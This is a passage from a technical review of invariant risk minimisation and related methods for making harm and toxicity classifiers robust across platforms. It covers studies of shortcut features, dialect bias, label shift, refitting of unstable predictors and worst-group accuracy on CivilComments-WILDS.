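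Grunenwald and colleagues also varied the difference between the training environments while holding the shortcut's average strength constant. When the environments were identical, IRM had no difference to detect and behaved like ERM. A small difference was often enough for the penalty to start working, and accuracy under reversal tended to rise as the difference grew. This is encouraging for platforms that differ only slightly, but all these tests had balanced classes. Grunenwald and colleagues acknowledge that changing base rates would cause difficulties for IRM when the label comes before the text.

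Two details of the tuning weaken the results. First, the researchers chose the penalty weight of 100 for its accuracy in out-of-distribution tests, so IRM benefited from information about the kind of shift it would face. Second, ERM beat IRM under confounding in every comparison in the tuning search, by about 1 to 15 points, across all three collections, four levels of label noise and four penalty weights. ERM's accuracy never fell below 73% in those comparisons, so the shortcut may have done less damage than in the main test. IRM's advantage under confounding evidently depends on how the researchers set up the shift.

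Grunenwald and colleagues then tried a natural association, between gender and profession in online biographies. For ten pairs of professions, such as physician and nurse, they resampled the biographies so that gender matched the stereotype 99% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. They also flipped a quarter of the training labels so that the text about the profession wouldn't overwhelm the gender signal. On a test set of only people who went against the stereotype, ERM averaged 43% accuracy and IRM 79%. The gain was larger for pairs of similar professions (44 points) than for dissimilar ones (27 points). The idea of information cost would suggest this, because an unstable feature adds more information when the invariant features are less predictive, and ERM then relies on it more heavily.

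### When a stronger penalty reduces accuracy

The main test inserted meaningless words, but a language model has already learned many associations with the name of a minority. Another test by Grunenwald and colleagues is a closer parallel because it put actors' names into film reviews. They replaced a name in 5% of the training reviews, using Morgan Freeman mostly in positive reviews and Adam Sandler mostly in negative ones. The names matched the sentiment every time in one environment and 85% of the time in the other.

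The test combined unmodified reviews, copies in which the actor's name matched the sentiment, and copies in which the name was misleading. The last two columns show how many points lower the classifier's accuracy was on the copies with misleading names than on the unmodified reviews.

| Training | Overall accuracy | Loss on negative reviews | Loss on positive reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.9% | 22.1 | 15.1 |
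| IRM, λ = 10 | 74.5% | 17.9 | 11.4 |
| IRM, λ = 50 | 73.2% | 13.4 | 3.1 |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 70.4% | 14.8 | −5.1 |

A weak penalty slightly reduced reliance on the names and did not hurt overall accuracy. At λ = 100, the average effect of a misleading name was small, but accuracy on unmodified reviews fell from 75.9% to 71.6%. Those reviews contain no planted shortcut, so the penalty must have also removed useful predictive information.

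The negative number in the last row shows another problem. Adam Sandler's name made the classifier more accurate on positive reviews, so it had begun to treat the name as a sign of praise. It was still sensitive to Morgan Freeman's name in negative reviews, and the two effects partly cancelled in the average. A developer who used a single λ for the names of several minorities could similarly overcorrect for one and leave the bias against another in place. An average over the groups might not reveal either error.

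### Causal features under natural shifts

Researchers created all these reversals. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, examined shifts that arose naturally, using 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The data were tables rather than text, with columns such as age and education, so Nastl and Hardt could consult existing research on whether each column caused the outcome.

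For each task, the researchers compared models trained on three sets of features: those that are almost certainly causes, a wider set of "arguably causal" features, and all available features. For predicting diabetes, for example, they classed education and past smoking as causes, obesity as arguably causal, and high blood pressure as an effect. Obesity was harder to class because it raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also lead to weight gain.

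In all 16 tasks, models using every feature were the most accurate both in-distribution and out-of-distribution, within the margins of error. Models using the wider causal set came second, and those using the strict causal set came last. In seven tasks, the models using the strict set did little more than predict the most common label. For two hospital tasks, that set contained 5 of 7,491 features.

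The causal models weren't more stable either. The drop in accuracy between environments was significantly smaller with all features in seven tasks. It was smaller with the strict causes in only one, hospital mortality, where those models predicted the majority label, much as a harm classifier would if it labeled everything harmless.

In all five tasks that included effects of the outcome as features, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in new environments. Eight tasks had enough training environments to run IRM, risk extrapolation and three related methods, and none of these methods did better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features.

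Nastl and Hardt anticipated the objection that they had misclassified some features. They removed single causes, added single features to the wider set, and tried 500 random subsets per task. No subset clearly beat the full set, except in the task of predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. There, accuracy improved when they removed the skill that the question tested, which is almost certainly a cause of the answer.

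They claim that common datasets don't contain shifts large enough to favor causal features. They don't dispute that causal features have the best worst-case guarantee when shifts can be arbitrarily large, and their own simulations confirm that causal features do better if the shift is strong enough. They also suggest a simple reason why ordinary models succeed. If two environments contain the same kinds of cases in different proportions, and each kind has the same probability of the outcome in both, the best predictor for one environment is also the best for the other. A model close to that predictor therefore gains nothing from dropping features.

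### Replies to the tabular results

One reply is that the causal features weren't invariant. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the tasks with the largest gaps between causal and full models: income, public health coverage and voting. The relation to the outcome changed most for many of the features classed as causal and barely changed for many of the others, so selecting causal features had discarded stable features and kept unstable ones. Race and place of birth, for instance, were classed as causes of income, but their relation to income differed considerably between environments.

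This criticism of treating causal features as a substitute for invariant ones is fair, but it explains only part of the results. IRM is supposed to find stable features whether or not they are causes, and it didn't help in any of the eight tasks where Nastl and Hardt tested it. The reanalysis also covers just three tasks, chosen for their large gaps, and it identifies stable features by comparing environments after the fact, which a developer can't do for a platform without labelled data.

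Machlanski and colleagues suggest that unobserved causes could explain the instability. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2026) develop this idea in *When Shifts Happen*. Suppose a hidden factor influences both the features and the label, and is more common in some environments than in others. The relation between the visible features and the label then changes across environments, even if every causal mechanism stays the same. Features that are neither causes nor effects of the label can still help, because they carry information about the hidden factor. Adding them reduces how much the label still depends on the environment once the features are known.

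A moderation classifier that is given only the comment lacks the author's record of past warnings, which could be relevant to the label. The author's spelling or choice of topic might correlate with that record. Those features have no direct bearing on whether the comment breaks the rules, but removing them could make the classifier both less accurate and less stable.

In one experiment by Reddy and colleagues, an ordinary neural network was 83.7% accurate in-distribution and 80.9% out-of-distribution, while IRM was 67.7% and 65.5% accurate. IRM's accuracy fell slightly less between environments, by 2.2 points compared with 2.8, but it started 16 points lower. A smaller drop is therefore a poor reason to choose a method unless its accuracy in the new environment is also higher.

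The results with reversed shortcuts and those with natural shifts are compatible because the shifts differ in severity. Harm classifiers could face either kind. A mention of a minority group may be a strong sign of abuse on one forum and almost no sign of it on another, and a change like that is closer to the planted shortcuts than to most changes in income or hospital data. But developers can't learn from the training environments how much the next platform will differ from them.

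A small labelled sample from the new platform can help a developer decide which features to use. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, study a developer who has several candidate models, each trained on a feature set that might be invariant. In their example, a model for skin cancer could use only the causes of the disease, or the causes and one symptom. Leaving out the symptom wastes information if its relation to the disease is the same in the new population, but including it causes errors if that relation has changed.

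For linear regression, it has been proved that the number of labelled examples needed to benefit reliably from the best candidate is roughly inversely proportional to its advantage over the others. Larger shifts tend to create larger differences between the candidates, so a small sample is most useful when choosing the wrong candidate would do the most harm.

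## Keeping unstable features and adapting them to each setting

A developer has to discard an unstable feature only if the classifier must use it in the same way everywhere. In the earlier example, *C* agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment, and *S* agrees with it 85% of the time in training. Suppose *S* agrees with the label only 10% of the time on a new platform. A classifier that still follows *S* is right 10% of the time on that platform, and one that uses only *C* is right 75% of the time. But a cue that is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as one that is right 90% of the time, so a classifier that learns to predict the opposite of what *S* indicates on that platform reaches 90% accuracy.

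### Combining a stable and an unstable predictor

Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, divide the classifier into a stable predictor, which is the same everywhere, and an unstable predictor, which the developer refits in each environment. Each gives a probability of harm, and a simple formula combines them:

log-odds of harm given *C* and *S* = log-odds given *C* + log-odds given *S* − log-odds of the base rate

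The last term corrects for counting the base rate twice, since both predictors already include it. If half the texts on the new platform are harmful, that term is zero. When *C* indicates harm, the odds of harm are 3 to 1, and when *S* does, they are 1 to 9. If both cues indicate harm, the odds that the text is harmful are therefore 1 to 3, a probability of 25%.

The formula assumes that *C* and *S* are independent given the label, which means that among the harmful texts on a platform, the value of *C* gives no information about the value of *S*, and the same is true among the harmless texts.

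### Refitting without local labels

If the developer has labelled texts from the new platform, fitting the unstable predictor is ordinary training. Eastwood and colleagues show how to do it with unlabelled texts, by using the stable predictor's guesses as labels:

1. In training, the developer splits the network's output into a stable part and an unstable part. One penalty, such as IRM's, keeps the stable part's relation to the label constant, and another pushes the two parts towards independence given the label.
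2. The developer calibrates the stable predictor, so that 75% of the texts it scores at 0.75 really are harmful.
3. The stable predictor scores unlabelled texts from the new platform. A text with a score of 0.75 counts as three-quarters harmful and one-quarter harmless.
4. The program estimates how accurate these guesses are within each class. In the example, harmful texts score 0.75 three-quarters of the time and 0.25 otherwise, so the guesses are right for 62.5% of harmful texts on average. The figure for harmless texts is the same.
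5. The program fits the unstable predictor to the guesses, using only the unstable features. Among texts where *S* indicates harm, the guesses label 40% as harmful.
6. The program corrects that 40% for the errors in the guesses, and combines the two predictors with the formula above.

Let *a*₁ and *a*₀ be the accuracy of the guesses on harmful and harmless texts. The correction is

probability of harm given *S* = (guessed share + *a*₀ − 1) / (*a*₀ + *a*₁ − 1).

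In the example, this is (0.40 + 0.625 − 1) / 0.25 = 0.10, which is the true probability. The program has learned, without any labels from the new platform, that *S* now indicates harmlessness.

The fifth step leaves out the stable features because the program would learn nothing from fitting the combined classifier to the guesses. The stable predictor already matches its own guesses, so the best thing to add to it is zero.

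Eastwood and colleagues prove that, with enough unlabelled texts, the result approaches the best possible classifier for the new environment. The stable predictor only has to be better than chance, though a weak one needs more data. They give the efficiency of a guessed label relative to a true one as *a*₀ + *a*₁ − 1, which is a quarter in this example.

The guarantee also requires the stable predictor to be truly stable and well calibrated on the new platform. The insult on Forums A and B would not qualify, because it implies a much higher probability of harm on B than on A. Adragna and colleagues point out that noisy toxicity labels could obscure an invariant relation, which may make a stable predictor difficult to find.

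### Tests on images and synthetic data

The table shows accuracy on Colored MNIST in test environments where colour agrees with the label at different rates. Self-training here means updating the whole network on its own predictions, without separating stable features from unstable ones.

| Method | 90% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88.5% | 79.7% | 52.5% | 25.1% | 16.4% |
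| ERM with self-training | 90.0% | 80.2% | 50.1% | 19.6% | 9.9% |
| IRM | 70.3% | 70.4% | 69.9% | 69.8% | 69.6% |
| IRM with self-training | 89.4% | 79.5% | 63.5% | 76.4% | 87.2% |
| Stable predictor plus refitted unstable one | 90.5% | 79.8% | 69.2% | 79.3% | 88.7% |

The combined method does about as well as ERM where colour is reliable and far better than IRM where colour is reversed. Self-training makes ERM worse when colour is misleading, because ERM's predictions rely on colour and training on them makes the network rely on it even more. IRM with self-training does nearly as well as the combined method at the extremes but scores about six points lower where colour is useless.

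Much of the improvement comes from the corrections. With colour reversed, the stable predictor alone scored 70.6%, and a basic version that treated its guesses as correct scored 78.0%. Calibration and error correction raised this to 84.9%, and repeating the procedure for five rounds brought it to 88.7%, close to the 89.0% from refitting with true labels. But the researchers chose the main training settings using labelled data from the test environment, a common practice with Colored MNIST that they call far from ideal.

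The gains were smaller on more realistic images. On PACS, refitting added between 2 and 3 points to the stable predictor's accuracy in each of the four styles, and the result beat ERM in all four. On Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from five hospitals, every properly tuned method scored about 90%. Eastwood and colleagues explain that their method should help only where enforcing stability helps, and IRM did no better than ERM on that dataset. They did not test their method on text.

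### Why harmful text can break the independence assumption

Suppose the stable feature is whether a comment contains a slur, and the unstable one is whether it mentions a minority. Half the comments on a new forum mention the minority, often because members of that minority are discussing abuse they have received, so slurs are more common in those comments. As in training, 50% of all comments with a slur are harmful, and 10% of those without one are.

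| Comment | Share of comments | Really harmful | Stable predictor | After refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slur and mention | 25% | 40% | 50% | 75% |
| Slur, no mention | 12.5% | 70% | 50% | 0% |
| Mention, no slur | 25% | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Neither | 37.5% | 10% | 10% | 0% |

On this forum, 25% of comments are harmful whether or not they mention the minority. But the stable predictor estimates that 30% of comments with a mention are harmful and 20% of those without one, because slurs are more common in comments with a mention. The correction treats this gap as a real difference in harm and multiplies it by five, which gives probabilities of 50% with a mention and 0% without. At a threshold of 50%, the refitted classifier removes every comment that contains both a slur and a mention, although most of these are harmless. It also allows every comment that contains a slur but no mention,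 although most of these are harmful.

The method can also miss useful information. Suppose slurs are harmless when the author belongs to the targeted group and harmful otherwise, and signs of membership are equally common in comments with and without slurs. The stable predictor then predicts harm equally often with and without those signs, so refitting gives them no weight even though they determine whether a slur is harmful.

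A violation can do less damage than in these severe examples. In one synthetic test by Eastwood and colleagues where the features were not independent given the label, their method scored 88.6% and IRM 69.6%. They suggest that the violation in that test environment was weak, and argue informally that correcting the guesses usually works better than treating them as correct. For a harm classifier, labeling some comments of each kind in the table would be prudent before relying on the refitted version.

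### Stability within groups of similar environments

Partial invariance relaxes IRM by requiring a feature to be stable only within a group of similar environments. Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues (2021), in *Balancing Robustness and Fairness via Partial Invariance*, motivate it with hate-speech detection on ethnic community forums. Some expressions mean the same thing on every forum, but others have a meaning specific to one community, and IRM would discard those.

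A later paper, *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance* (Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues, 2023), illustrates the idea with a number *y* that depends on two causes:

*y* = *x*₁ + *c* · *x*₂ + noise

*c* is +1 in some environments and −1 in others. In moderation, *x*₂ could be a word that is an insult on some forums and a friendly greeting on others. Because *c* varies, IRM has to discard *x*₂. If the developer groups the environments by their value of *c*, *x*₂ is stable within each group and IRM can use it. When the causes and the noise all have a variance of 1, this grouping reduces the average squared error from 2 to 1.

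Such a classifier can be trained by partitioning, which uses only the data from the chosen group, or by conditioning, which uses all the data for the ordinary loss but applies the invariance penalty only within the group. Conditioning helps when data are scarce.

The 2021 paper tested the idea only on artificial data, with 24 environments that each contained two overlapping classes of numbers. When the environments were similar, using more groups reduced the average error but made error rates less equal across environments. Grouping usually made little difference when the environments differed greatly.

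The 2023 paper used real data and grouped most of it by date, on the assumption that recent years resemble the future. The tasks in the table are predicting house prices, classifying terms in scientific papers, and identifying which of two conferences published a paper. The last column is for partial invariance by partitioning.

| Task | ERM, all years | ERM, recent years | IRM, all years | IRM, recent years |
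|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices (squared error, lower is better) | 0.475 | 0.431 | 0.522 | 0.427 |
| Scientific terms (accuracy) | 80.0% | 80.4% | 79.5% | 80.7% |
| Conferences (accuracy) | 86.2% | 87.5% | 84.6% | 88.2% |

Partial invariance improved on IRM in all three tasks, but ERM also improved when it used only recent data. The remaining advantage over ERM was less than one percentage point in the two text tasks, within the variation between runs. For house prices, the advantage was negligible on average, though the error in the worst decade fell from 0.96 to 0.87. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from choosing relevant data rather than from the penalty.

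Results on photographs of cats and dogs were mixed. Choraria and colleagues tested four cases, varying how much the training images differed from the test images. Partial invariance averaged 73% accuracy and ERM 62%, but in one case partial invariance scored 49% while IRM scored 76%. In another test, where some combinations of animal and setting were rare in training, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 72%, compared with 34% for IRM and at most 60% for partial invariance.

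Neither paper includes a test on toxicity data. A moderation team could group platforms by policy, which would let a classifier use features that identify posts that some policies allow and others prohibit. But the team would need to know which group a new platform belongs to. Choraria and colleagues note that the work needed to find the right group without such information grows exponentially with the number of environments. Grouping also leaves fewer environments in each group, which makes it easier for unstable cues to combine into one that looks stable.

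### Learning features specific to each source

In *Exploiting Domain-Specific Features to Enhance Domain Generalization*, Bui, Tran and colleagues (2021) train a network to learn both shared and source-specific features. The shared features are trained as in DANN, to make their source hard to identify, while the specific features are trained to make it easy to identify. A penalty on the covariance between the two sets discourages duplication, and the final classifier uses both.

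To make the source-specific features useful in new settings, training repeatedly sets aside some sources to stand in for new ones, adjusts the features on the other sources, and tests whether the adjustment helps on those set aside. Bui and colleagues report results competitive with leading methods on image benchmarks.

They also prove that restricting a classifier to shared features loses information about the label on the training sources whenever the specific features add any. Bui and colleagues acknowledge that this information is not guaranteed to be relevant in a new environment. Eastwood and colleagues object that the method uses the specific features in the new environment just as it did in training, which can reduce accuracy if the features' relation to the label has changed.

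The approach looks especially risky for collections with many single-label datasets, like Fomin's, because rewarding features that identify the source would encourage the classifier even more to predict the label from the source.

### Cheaper corrections

Most of these methods change how the developer trains the network. Several simpler corrections work on a classifier that already exists.

| Correction | What changes | What it needs from the new platform |
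|---|---|---|
| Base-rate adjustment | The odds for every text, by the same factor | The new base rate, or unlabelled texts if the error rates haven't changed |
| New threshold | Which scores trigger action | Harmless texts, or unlabelled traffic if harm is rare |
| Recalibration | How extreme the scores are | Labelled texts of both classes |
| Retraining the last layer | The weight on each feature | More labelled texts of both classes, including some where the shortcut fails |

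Adjusting for the base rate means multiplying the odds of harm by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old ones. It is the right correction under label shift, and the developer can estimate the new base rate without labels if recall and the false-positive rate are the same as before:

base rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

For example, if a classifier with a recall of 57% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 3.8% of comments, the estimated base rate is 5%. The estimate becomes unreliable when harm is rare. If the true base rate is 0.1% and the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 1.1%, the formula gives 0.28%, almost three times the true rate.

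Setting a threshold is easier when harm is rare, because ordinary traffic is then a good substitute for labelled harmless texts. If one text in a thousand is harmful, a threshold that flags 1% of all traffic has a false-positive rate between 0.9% and 1%. This method needs no labels, but it doesn't measure how many harmful texts the classifier misses.

Recalibration makes scores match observed frequencies. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides every log-odds by the same number, chosen on labelled data. Neither this nor a base-rate adjustment changes the order of the scores, so neither can improve recall at a fixed false-positive rate. A classifier that ranks friendly comments mentioning a minority above real abuse will still do so after either correction.

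A developer can retrain only the last layer, freezing the rest of the network and refitting the final weights on local labels. This may be enough because a network trained with ERM often learns the stable features too but gives them too little weight. Eastwood and colleagues cite several studies in which this procedure outperformed more elaborate methods on benchmarks with shortcuts.

The number of labels needed depends on the size of the change. A couple of dozen are enough to show that a cue's agreement with the label has fallen from 85% to 10%, but it takes about 150 to distinguish 80% from 70% reliably. A yes-or-no output layer on BERT has 768 weights, so fitting all of them to so few labels would mostly fit noise. The developer could instead keep the weights close to their old values, or refit only the balance between a stable and an unstable score.

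### When harm is rare or labels come late

If 0.1% of comments are harmful, a random sample of 1,000 contains one harmful comment on average, and about 37% of such samples contain none. Collecting 100 harmful examples would mean labelling about 100,000 comments. Labelling only the comments that the classifier flags takes much less work, but it provides no examples of the harm the classifier misses. User reports include some of the missed comments, but they overrepresent the kinds of harm that readers are more likely to report.

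*DriftGuard* (2026) proposes a compromise for toxicity moderation. It monitors particular kinds of harm and signs of model error as well as the overall distribution of comments, because coded language or abuse of one group can increase while the overall distribution barely changes. This monitoring would also help when an unstable cue stops appearing, a failure that is otherwise hard to notice. When the indicators show a relevant change, the system updates the classifier on a selected mix of difficult examples instead of a random sample or the full training set. The selected sample has an artificial base rate, so the developer should calibrate the updated classifier on ordinary traffic before setting its threshold.

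Late labels can make refitting worse than using *C* alone. Suppose *S* switches every few months between agreeing with the label 85% of the time and 10% of the time. With up-to-date labels, refitting gains 10 points over *C* alone in the first state and 15 in the second. But after each switch, the refitted classifier uses *S* in the wrong direction until new labels arrive, and is 60 to 65 points worse than *C* alone. If *S* spends equal time in both states, refitting is worthwhile only if the labels are out of date less than a sixth of the time. A developer who expects *S* to change too often for that should use *C* alone.

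Test-time adaptation avoids the delay by updating a classifier on incoming texts without labels. Tent, a well-known method, adjusts the network to make its predictions more confident. *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) compares such methods on tasks that include toxicity detection, using 133,782 comments from a dataset where mentions of certain groups are misleadingly linked to toxicity in training. The methods process 64 comments at a time. If 0.1% of comments are harmful, about 94% of batches that size contain no harmful comment, so a live system would adapt almost entirely to harmless text. Raising confidence also doesn't help when the classifier is confidently wrong, as happened with ERM plus self-training on Colored MNIST.

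*Shedding the Facades, Connecting the Domains* (2026), which adapts detectors of hateful video, argues that most test-time methods suit routine changes, such as image corruption or a new visual style, but cope poorly with the irregular ways hateful content evolves. Its method connects old and new material through supposedly invariant "hateful cores", such as the gender or race of the people targeted. The targets of hate may well change more slowly than its vocabulary, but detecting that a video attacks a group is harder than detecting that it mentions one. An adaptation method that treats the mention as the stable feature will use an unstable cue to correct the others.

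## Changes in user population and in the groups discussed

The comments on a forum can change because people start discussing different groups, or because different people start writing. After a terrorist attack, the same users may mention Muslims much more often. If a site becomes popular with Black teenagers, more comments may be written in African American English (AAE), a variety of English common among African Americans, even if the topics stay the same. Either change can alter how a feature relates to harm.

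Changes in the user population are harder to study than changes in the groups discussed, because a comment's text usually shows whom it mentions but seldom shows who wrote it. Researchers therefore estimate the writer's dialect from the wording. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), for example, uses a topic model trained on 60 million tweets to estimate the probability that a tweet is in African American English (AAE).

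### How mentions and dialects become linked to harm

Sampling can link mentions of a group to harm even if every label is right. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites Dixon and colleagues (2018), who showed that a group's name can become a false signal of toxicity when it appears disproportionately in abusive training examples. A dataset might contain many insults that use the word "gay" and few ordinary conversations among gay people. Adding more of those conversations would weaken the link.

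Annotation can create a link between dialect and toxicity labels even in a balanced sample. Sap and colleagues (2019) found that markers of African American English (AAE) correlated with toxicity labels in widely used datasets. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label AAE tweets as offensive as they were other tweets. Annotators were significantly less likely to call an AAE tweet offensive when they were told its likely dialect, so some of the original labels probably reflected unfamiliarity with the dialect. Sap and colleagues (2022) found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

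Biased labels are a difficult problem for invariance methods, which discard only relations that vary between settings. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets, and all five predicted abuse at substantially higher rates for tweets in African American English (AAE). If annotators everywhere misjudge a dialect in the same way, the dialect predicts the label in every setting, which gives invariant risk minimization (IRM) no basis for discarding it. If the test labels contain the same mistake, they also hide the problem, because a classifier that correctly allows a friendly AAE tweet is marked wrong.

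### IRM when the link to a group reverses

Mentions of a group are a more promising target for IRM, since their relation to toxicity can differ greatly between forums. Adragna and colleagues tested this on about 450,000 reader comments from Civil Comments, which annotators had labelled for toxicity and for the groups mentioned. They built three environments modelled on Colored MNIST, with the mention of a group in place of colour. In every environment, half the comments were toxic and half mentioned the group. In one training environment, 80% of toxic comments and 20% of non-toxic ones mentioned the group. In the other, the figures were 90% and 10%. The test environment reversed the pattern, with 10% of toxic comments and 90% of non-toxic ones mentioning the group.

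The researchers turned each comment into a list of numbers with Sentence-BERT, a pretrained language model they left unchanged. They trained a logistic regression on those numbers with either ERM or IRMv1, and repeated the test for four groups. The neurodiversity category covers mental illness and intellectual or learning disabilities. The last column, calculated from the reported results, gives the share of comments from the reversed environment at which the two methods would be equally accurate.

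| Group mentioned | ERM, in-distribution | IRM, in-distribution | ERM, reversed | IRM, reversed | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 85.3% | 80.6% | 48.2% | 58.1% | 32% |
| Muslims | 84.7% | 81.1% | 48.6% | 57.0% | 30% |
| LGBTQ people | 84.4% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 60.5% | 54% |
| Neurodiversity | 83.0% | 80.3% | 63.0% | 62.5% | None |

IRM gained 5 to 10 points for three groups and nothing for neurodiversity, compared with about 50 points on Colored MNIST. One reason for the smaller gains is that a mention of a group is much harder to detect in an embedding than colour is in an image, so ERM relied on it less. A classifier that used only the mention would have scored 10% in the reversed environment, well below ERM's result for any group.

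Adragna and colleagues checked this explanation by adding a yes-or-no input for whether the comment mentioned the group. ERM's accuracy in the reversed environment fell by 8 to 16 points and IRM's by 2 to 6, which suggests that IRM relies less on the mention. With the extra input, IRM also beat ERM for neurodiversity, by 56.8% to 47.0%. IRM may therefore have shown no gain in the main test only because the embeddings contained little information about whether the comment mentioned the group.

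For Colored MNIST, researchers can estimate how well IRM could have done by removing the colour and retraining. They cannot cleanly remove the group from a comment. In Civil Comments, the "Muslim" tag could apply to a remark about politics in a Muslim-majority country, a demand that immigrants go home, or an Eid greeting. Adragna and colleagues instead trained a classifier on about 26,000 comments that mentioned no group, and it was 80.3% accurate. IRM closed between a fifth and a third of the gap to that accuracy for the three groups where it helped. This ceiling is a rough estimate, because comments that mention no group could be easier to judge.

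Even these gains may be overstated. The researchers chose their settings partly by accuracy in the test environment. They also chose logistic regression partly because they expected a simple model to learn shortcuts more easily and so benefit more from IRM.

They measured fairness in the reversed environment in two ways. Demographic parity compares the share of comments flagged among those with the mention and those without it. Equalised odds compares the error rates for these two groups by averaging the gap in false-positive rates and the gap in false-negative rates.

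| Group mentioned | Equalised-odds gap, ERM | Equalised-odds gap, IRM | Parity gap, ERM | Parity gap, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 49.6 points | 29.8 | 10.3 | 2.4 |
| Muslims | 48.8 | 32.5 | 9.8 | 2.0 |
| LGBTQ people | 38.2 | 23.6 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| Neurodiversity | 26.9 | 25.0 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Equalised odds is the more useful measure here, because a small parity gap doesn't indicate a good classifier. In the reversed environment, 10% of comments with the mention are toxic, compared with 90% of those without it, so a perfect classifier would have a parity gap of 80 points. IRM reduced the equalised-odds gap for every group, but the gap for comments that mention Black people was still 30 points, which means the classifier treated them very differently from other comments.

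### Comment length as an invariant feature

Adragna and colleagues also examined which features IRM was using and concluded that it was using comment length. They replaced Sentence-BERT with FastText, which gives each word a fixed list of numbers, and either summed or averaged those numbers across each comment. The sum and the average reflect the same mix of words, but the sum tends to grow with comment length. Both versions included the yes-or-no input for the mention. The table shows averages over the four groups.

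| How word vectors were combined | ERM, in-distribution | IRM, in-distribution | ERM, reversed | IRM, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 84.5% | 80.0% | 56.5% | 62.3% |
| Average | 85.1% | 50.0% | 12.0% | 50.0% |

With averages, ERM relied almost entirely on the mention, and IRM did no better than guessing in either setting. Without length, IRM had apparently learned no invariant feature.

Length doesn't make a comment toxic, and Adragna and colleagues expect it to be a less useful predictor on Twitter, which restricts length. The design of the environments helps explain why length looked invariant. All the comments came from the same source, and the environments were built to differ in how closely mentions of a group tracked toxicity. Many other features that predicted toxicity in Civil Comments would therefore also have looked invariant, whether or not they would transfer. More environments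 of this kind wouldn't reveal that length is a poor choice, but adding a site where people write much shorter comments might.

The evidence for the length explanation is indirect, though. Averaging also makes the classifier's inputs smaller, so using them requires larger weights, which the training procedure discouraged. The classifier may have relied little on the words for that reason, since the average of a comment's word vectors probably contains some stable information about toxicity. Testing IRM on comments of equal length would separate the two explanations.

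### Worst-group accuracy on CivilComments-WILDS

In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) built a widely used benchmark from the same comments without changing how often identity mentions and toxicity occur together. Its 16 groups are the toxic and the non-toxic comments that mention each of eight identities. A classifier's score is its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the group it handles worst. The researchers fine-tuned DistilBERT in several ways.

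| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Equal sampling of toxic and non-toxic comments | 89.8% | 69.2% |
| Equal sampling by toxicity and mention of Black people | 89.2% | 66.2% |
| The same sampling with the CORAL penalty | 88.7% | 65.6% |
| The same sampling with the IRM penalty | 88.8% | 66.3% |
| Group DRO by toxicity and mention of Black people | 89.9% | 70.0% |

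The sampling used with IRM does just as well without the IRM penalty, so the penalty does not appear to explain IRM's ten-point lead over ERM. Koh and colleagues point this out, and their tuning selected the smallest penalty weights they tried for both IRM and CORAL. Sampling toxic and non-toxic comments equally, without using identity information, comes within a point of Group DRO.

Much of that gain may amount to a change of threshold. Toxic comments are a small minority, so ERM gives low scores and misses many of them. This was the problem in its worst groups, and it correctly classified only 57.4% of the toxic comments that mention religions other than Christianity and Islam. Training on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments raises the scores, which has much the same effect as lowering the threshold, and an operator could lower the threshold without retraining.

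Raising the scores also makes it easier to see which harmless comments the classifier flags. The next table gives accuracies for models that used Group DRO to balance toxic and non-toxic comments. The share of toxic comments is calculated from the group sizes in the test data.

| Group mentioned | Share toxic | Accuracy on non-toxic comments | Accuracy on toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christians | 9% | 92.6% | 69.2% |
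| Women | 14% | 90.0% | 73.7% |
| Other religions | 15% | 87.4% | 72.0% |
| Men | 15% | 88.4% | 75.1% |
| Muslims | 23% | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| LGBTQ people | 27% | 76.0% | 73.7% |
| White people | 28% | 73.4% | 78.8% |
| Black people | 32% | 72.2% | 79.6% |

The models flag harmless comments about a group more often when a larger share of the comments about that group are toxic. They flag 7% of non-toxic comments that mention Christians and 28% of those that mention Black people. A classifier would do this if it treated the mention of a group as evidence of toxicity, as in the example of the three news sites. But Koh and colleagues caution that comments about some groups may be harder to classify, for instance because annotators disagree more about them. Balancing the data by mentions of Black people helped slightly on comments that mention them but reduced accuracy on some others, such as non-toxic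 comments about LGBTQ people.

Later methods have improved little on Group DRO's 70.0%. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports that most methods struggle to exceed the low 70s. In *UNMASK* (2026), ERM scored 59.0% with BERT and 55.7% with RoBERTa, a similar language model. Retraining the last layer on balanced groups gave the best results, 71.8% and 72.1%. Some papers use four groups instead of 16, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

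Weak classifiers can do much worse. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) reports a model that was 44.0% accurate on non-toxic comments mentioning Black people, so it flagged more than half of them as toxic.

### Why the benchmark's groups are not natural environments

A high score on this benchmark is weak evidence of transfer to a new site. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) notes that all the test groups also appear in the training data. The articles are different, but the platform and the annotation process are the same. One comment can mention several identities, so the groups overlap, and some comments mention none.

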